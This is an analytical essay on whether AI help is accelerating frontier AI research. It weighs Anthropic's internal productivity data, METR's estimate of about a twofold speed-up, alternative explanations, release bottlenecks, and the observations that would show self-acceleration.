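AI coding agents probably didn't cause the acceleration. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, five months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. At that time Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. Epoch AI links the acceleration to several changes in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer.

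The acceleration may also be narrow. The measures that show it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can easily train on the results. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that labs haven't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration there.

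### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives direct evidence that AI helps develop AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

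Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if half of an engineer's job is work other than coding, and none of that work can be skipped or sped up, even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. The eightfold rise therefore means that the other work limits output less than this, or that much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which is to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

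Claude was less impressive at deciding what to try next. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

These figures support Mollick's first premise, but they don't measure how much faster the models are improving. METR tried to measure that in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount.

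METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

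METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

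The closer a measure is to what models can do, the smaller the speedup it shows. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Code per engineer had risen eightfold since 2024 and the release rate about fourfold, while capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. The release rate therefore overstates how much research has sped up, but by less than the volume of code or the staff's impressions do.

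Doubling the speed of progress would still be a very large effect. In Cotra's model, doubling it takes a four- to ninefold increase in researchers' labour. Cotra thinks that sustaining the faster pace now requires about a tenfold increase, because each new method is harder to find than the last. That is close to what the staff reported, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match is only weak support for the estimate.

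### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, responded to METR's findings with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to coding agents. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because it began training reasoning models at large scale a year after OpenAI did. If AI help had caused a further acceleration across the industry, the frontier should have sped up twice, but it sped up only once.

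Epoch AI's table partly supports this. A straight line fitted to Anthropic's successive best scores rises by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, and by about 19 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. Anthropic's launches were about 2.6 times as frequent in the second period, so the average gain per launch was smaller. Without Fable 5, the later slope falls to 16 points a year, so the size of Anthropic's acceleration depends heavily on one model.

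Models that Anthropic hadn't released strengthen METR's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models continue the steeper line after that jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

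However, either late adoption of reasoning methods or help from AI could produce a steeper slope, and METR's reasons for favouring the second explanation are mostly in the redacted evidence. METR's staff saw that evidence, so their conclusion should be taken seriously, but it covers one company over one year.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how useful AI is for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models that handle only short tasks can still speed up research, but a rise in benchmark scores may then speed it up less than Cotra's model suggests.

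### Why releases could slow while research speeds up

Anthropic's employees often use a model before the public does. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access. A strong internal model can help build its successor for months while no new model is released publicly. If labs kept more of their best models for their own research, the public release rate would fall just as self-improvement became more important.

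Labs may also slow down deliberately. On September 12, 2026, during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Testing and review can hold back releases even without such a decision. Suppose one team spends 20 days developing each model and 10 days testing it, so it releases one every 30 days. If AI halves the development time, the time between releases falls to 20 days and the release rate rises by half, although development is twice as fast. If the new models are also more dangerous and need 25 days of testing, the time between releases is 35 days, longer than before AI began to help.

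A lab can avoid this by testing one model while it develops the next, but only if it has enough people and chips to do both. Anthropic has already hit a similar bottleneck because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company compares this to Amdahl's law from computing, in which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed.

### Evidence that would favour self-acceleration

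Useful evidence has to be likely if AI is speeding up its own development and unlikely if it isn't. Several observations would meet that standard better than a rising release count:

- Gaps between releases shorten while the gain per release stays the same, the sign that Segreto looks for. So far the ECI has shown smaller gains instead.
- A lab that already trains reasoning models speeds up again. If nostalgebraist is right, each lab's slope should change once and then stay constant. OpenAI's had not changed again by the release of Astra.
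- The compute needed for a given capability falls faster and faster, without matching growth in research staff or experiment compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies to publish data on this. They would have to state the scale of the training runs, because some methods save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones.
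- Research speeds up soon after staff receive a stronger internal model, and most in the teams that use it most. Bigger budgets and launch calendars don't predict that pattern. A lab could test it by giving each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early.
- Progress also accelerates on tasks that a computer can't easily check. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems could explain faster progress in programming and mathematics, but it would explain a broad acceleration less well.

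Outsiders can look for the shorter gaps, the second change in slope and the broader progress in public scores, if Epoch AI or another evaluator keeps scoring old and new models on the same version of an index. The other observations require records that only the labs hold.
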